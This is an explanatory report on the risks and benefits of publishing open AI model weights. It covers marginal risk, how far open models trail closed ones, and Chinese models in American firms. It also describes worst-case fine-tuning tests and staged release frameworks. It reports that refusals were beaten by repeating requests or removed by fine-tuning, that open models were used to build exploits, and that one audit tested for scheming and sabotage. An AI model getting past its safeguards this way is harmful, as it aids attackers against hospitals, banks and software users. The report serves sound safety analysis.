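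The example favors hosting in one respect, because it gives a safe hosted model the same value as an open one. Supporters of openness would object that some benefits exist only when people have the weights. If a safe hosted model were worth less than about 8.7 points, waiting would be better than hosting. Hosting would still be better than releasing the weights now if a safe hosted model were worth more than 4 points.

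### The case for openness

Research is one of the benefits of open weights that hosting cannot fully provide. Some research into how a model works internally requires its weights, and outsiders who have them can check a developer's claims without its permission. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, which developed the open-weight model Inkling, points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is by studying open models. Developers of closed models also benefit from that research.

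Openness also pushes prices down. Any company can host an open model, so it is hard for one supplier to charge much more than the cost of running it. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek V4-Pro was released five months later, so openness does not explain all of the difference.

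A law firm or clinic can run an open model without sending its clients' records to anyone. A team whose language has few internet users can fine-tune the model for its own needs, even if a large developer might never think that worth doing. Companies and countries that hold the weights also depend less on a few suppliers, whose governments may cut off access. Foreign users of Fable had reason to consider that risk in June.

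Supporters also argue that openness helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one such attack can stop many more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

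Recent evidence supports the critic on at least one kind of attack. *Open-weight models*, a list of results from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive them in an update. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model might have been able to do the same, but its safeguards could have blocked the request and its developer could have noticed the attempt. Firefox's developers can make the attack harder by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

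Monitoring may also have deterred attackers from using AI at all. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used hosted models risked exposing their methods and targets, and that GLM-5.2 freed them from this risk. He relies partly on users' reports that the model is nearly as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it weaker than both at hacking. Even a weaker model removes the deterrent if it is good enough for the attack.

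Most of these benefits do not require a model that can write exploits. A clinic summarising patient records or a team translating a rare language could use a weaker model, or one without the dangerous knowledge. Defence is the main exception, because defenders often need the same skills as attackers. The case for openness is therefore stronger for ordinary abilities than for the most dangerous ones, though a developer can't always separate them.

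### Marginal risk and the sum of small steps

Supporters of openness also say that critics exaggerate the danger of any particular release. They focus on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that of existing models and tools. They argue that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can already get the same help for free.

How much risk an open-weight release adds depends on which existing models it is compared with. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model as good at hacking as Fable. The release could add risk even though Fable already exists, because Fable is protected by classifiers and Anthropic's monitoring, and the published model would have neither. A fair comparison would use what attackers can already get, including open models with their safeguards removed and closed models that are easy to jailbreak. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with existing open-weight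 models, which is a stricter test than comparing it with everything on the market.

Each release in a series can pass a fair comparison even if nobody would have approved them all at once. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds less than 1 point of risk, and twenty releases in a row each add 0.9. Every one passes, and together they add 18 points. Two developers could keep adding risk this way indefinitely, each citing the other's last model as the baseline for its next. Tse and colleagues report that Bengio and colleagues have warned about such accumulation, and they recommend that developers regularly review the total risk added.

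The combined risk from many releases is harder to reduce when the models are open-weight. If regulators noticed after the twentieth release that the total risk was too high, they could not withdraw the published weights, whereas they could order changes to models that were hosted.

A developer deciding alone can reasonably argue that holding back would not stop the series of small releases, because a rival will soon publish a similar model anyway. That argument is weak for a government or an industry body, whose rule would apply to the rival too. The benefits of many small releases also add up, so a large total risk does not by itself mean they should have been stopped.

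Like the severity scores for jailbreaks, marginal risk therefore also needs to be measured against a fixed baseline, such as the open models available at the start of 2026.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal-risk argument works best for models that are well behind others already public. The developer of the strongest open model can't rely on it, because no equivalent is available to download. How much risk such a release adds depends on how far ahead closed models are and how well their safeguards work.

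Researchers usually measure the gap in months, by asking how long ago the best closed model was as good as the best open one is now:

| Measurement | Subject | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

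AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from few simulations. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

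AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and looked at different models, so their two hacking estimates do not show that the gap grew between July and October. Epoch AI's May estimate of general ability averages the gap over the first months of 2026.

How a model compares with others can depend on the benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known software flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on a test of developing exploits. Finding a known flaw is only one part of an attack.

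Open models also have weaker safeguards while they catch up with closed ones. AISI met few refusals when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and it overcame those by repeating the request. AISI and CAISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI that was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations. An attacker may not need to fine-tune such a model to misuse it.

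A gap of about half a year between closed and open models limits how much one developer can gain by withholding its weights. In the worked example, waiting is valuable because it keeps the dangerous model out of reach. If an equivalent open model appears after six months, waiting prevents only the harm that would have occurred before then.

### Chinese models in American companies

The strongest open models now come mostly from China, so the concern is now dependence as well as misuse. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote that American businesses were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, adaptable and competitive with leading American systems.

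The investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the committees found that much of the use is hard to track.

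The chairs compare the models with telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models may be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. The chairs estimate that replacing a model can take months of work.

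Z.ai can never take back the weights it has released, although an American company could stop using GLM at any time if it accepted the cost. This permanence reduces one of the dangers the chairs describe. They mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, companies would lose access to future versions but keep the ones they had downloaded.

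The chairs also describe how an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They say an unnamed American developer found that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Anyone could remove the Z.ai model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power.

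The chairs conclude from this that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. That goes slightly beyond the measurements, since Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. The developer the chairs cite also competes with Z.ai. Still, a month or two makes little difference to a company that needs a year to repair its software.

The chairs found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative to Chinese models at the price and performance its companies want, and they recommend building one. An American model of similar ability would reduce dependence on China, but it would not reduce misuse, because a criminal could download it just as easily.

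### Testing for the worst case

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can host the model for a while, delay publication while defenders make repairs, and let outsiders audit it. The developer can also fine-tune the model for misuse to find out what others could get from it. Testing the model's refusals is not enough, because anyone with the weights can remove those refusals.

In an early example from August 2025, OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before publishing their weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as an agent on contests in which participants break into deliberately vulnerable systems. They then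 compared the fine-tuned versions with other open models and with closed ones.

The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might increase the biological ability available from open models, but only slightly. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a biology test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's open models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. The release therefore added little to what was already public, but public models were already nearly as good as experts on this test. OpenAI's comparison covers only the marginal risk, so it doesn't show whether the total risk was acceptable.

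OpenAI's researchers had more skill and computing power than most attackers, which makes their test more convincing. But they had limited time, and anyone who downloads the model can keep trying for years with tools that did not exist when OpenAI tested it. The result is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of what the weights can do.

Thinking Machines followed a similar plan in 2026 for Inkling and a smaller version of it. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Two of these were FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous help with hacking and weapons, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuned versions remained comparable to existing open models, so the company concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk.

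Neither Inkling model was at the frontier, which made the decision fairly easy. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the balance will change as its models become more capable.

### Staging the irreversible step

Thinking Machines also proposes releasing stronger models in stages. Defenders would get early hosted access to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted researchers could study its internals. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights.

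Hosted fine-tuning is a useful intermediate step because it gives people much of what they want from open weights. A hospital could adapt the model to its own discharge letters while the provider could still monitor use and close the account. Hosted fine-tuning also allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access, since a customer can try to train the refusals away. A developer can learn something from these attempts about what people will do once they have the weights.

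The sequence can stop before publication. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. But it has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would prevent that move, and it promises a more detailed framework later.

Tse and colleagues offer more structure. They would judge a model by where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do after determined fine-tuning, and how well society can withstand the harm. The result places the model in one of three zones:

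| Zone | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone removes the safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, or limit access to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release |

An open model would enter a stricter zone at a lower capability level than a hosted one, because the developer could not rely on monitoring or account checks. Under the framework, developers should also give auditors full access to the weights and test again whenever the training data, the tools or the form of release changes. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, only defences elsewhere in society remain.

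Developers assign the zones by overall judgement, with no separate test for each factor. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones without either breaking the rules, and an outsider would struggle to tell which was wrong.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai decided that the model's increased skill at finding and exploiting flaws called for safety testing before it released the weights. In August 2026, it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. It then offered broader hosted access, and after that released the weights.

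This was more cautious than a developer of open models had to be, and it shows that a developer can stage access and still publish the weights eventually. But the controlled period was short. Axios described the partner programme on 14 August, and the House chairs' account suggests that the weights were public by the end of September, so defenders had less than seven weeks with the model. Defenders in Glasswing had much longer, yet most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November.

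The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, suggests that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. This would preserve research access without full publication, but every recipient would have a copy that could leak, and one leak could have the same effect as publication. Developers would therefore need to limit the number of recipients and require strict security, or have researchers work on the developers' own computers.

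All these frameworks are voluntary on publication, and the most permissive developer can undo the others' restraint. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group. If the developer quoted by the House chairs is right, by the end of September anyone could download a model that built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.
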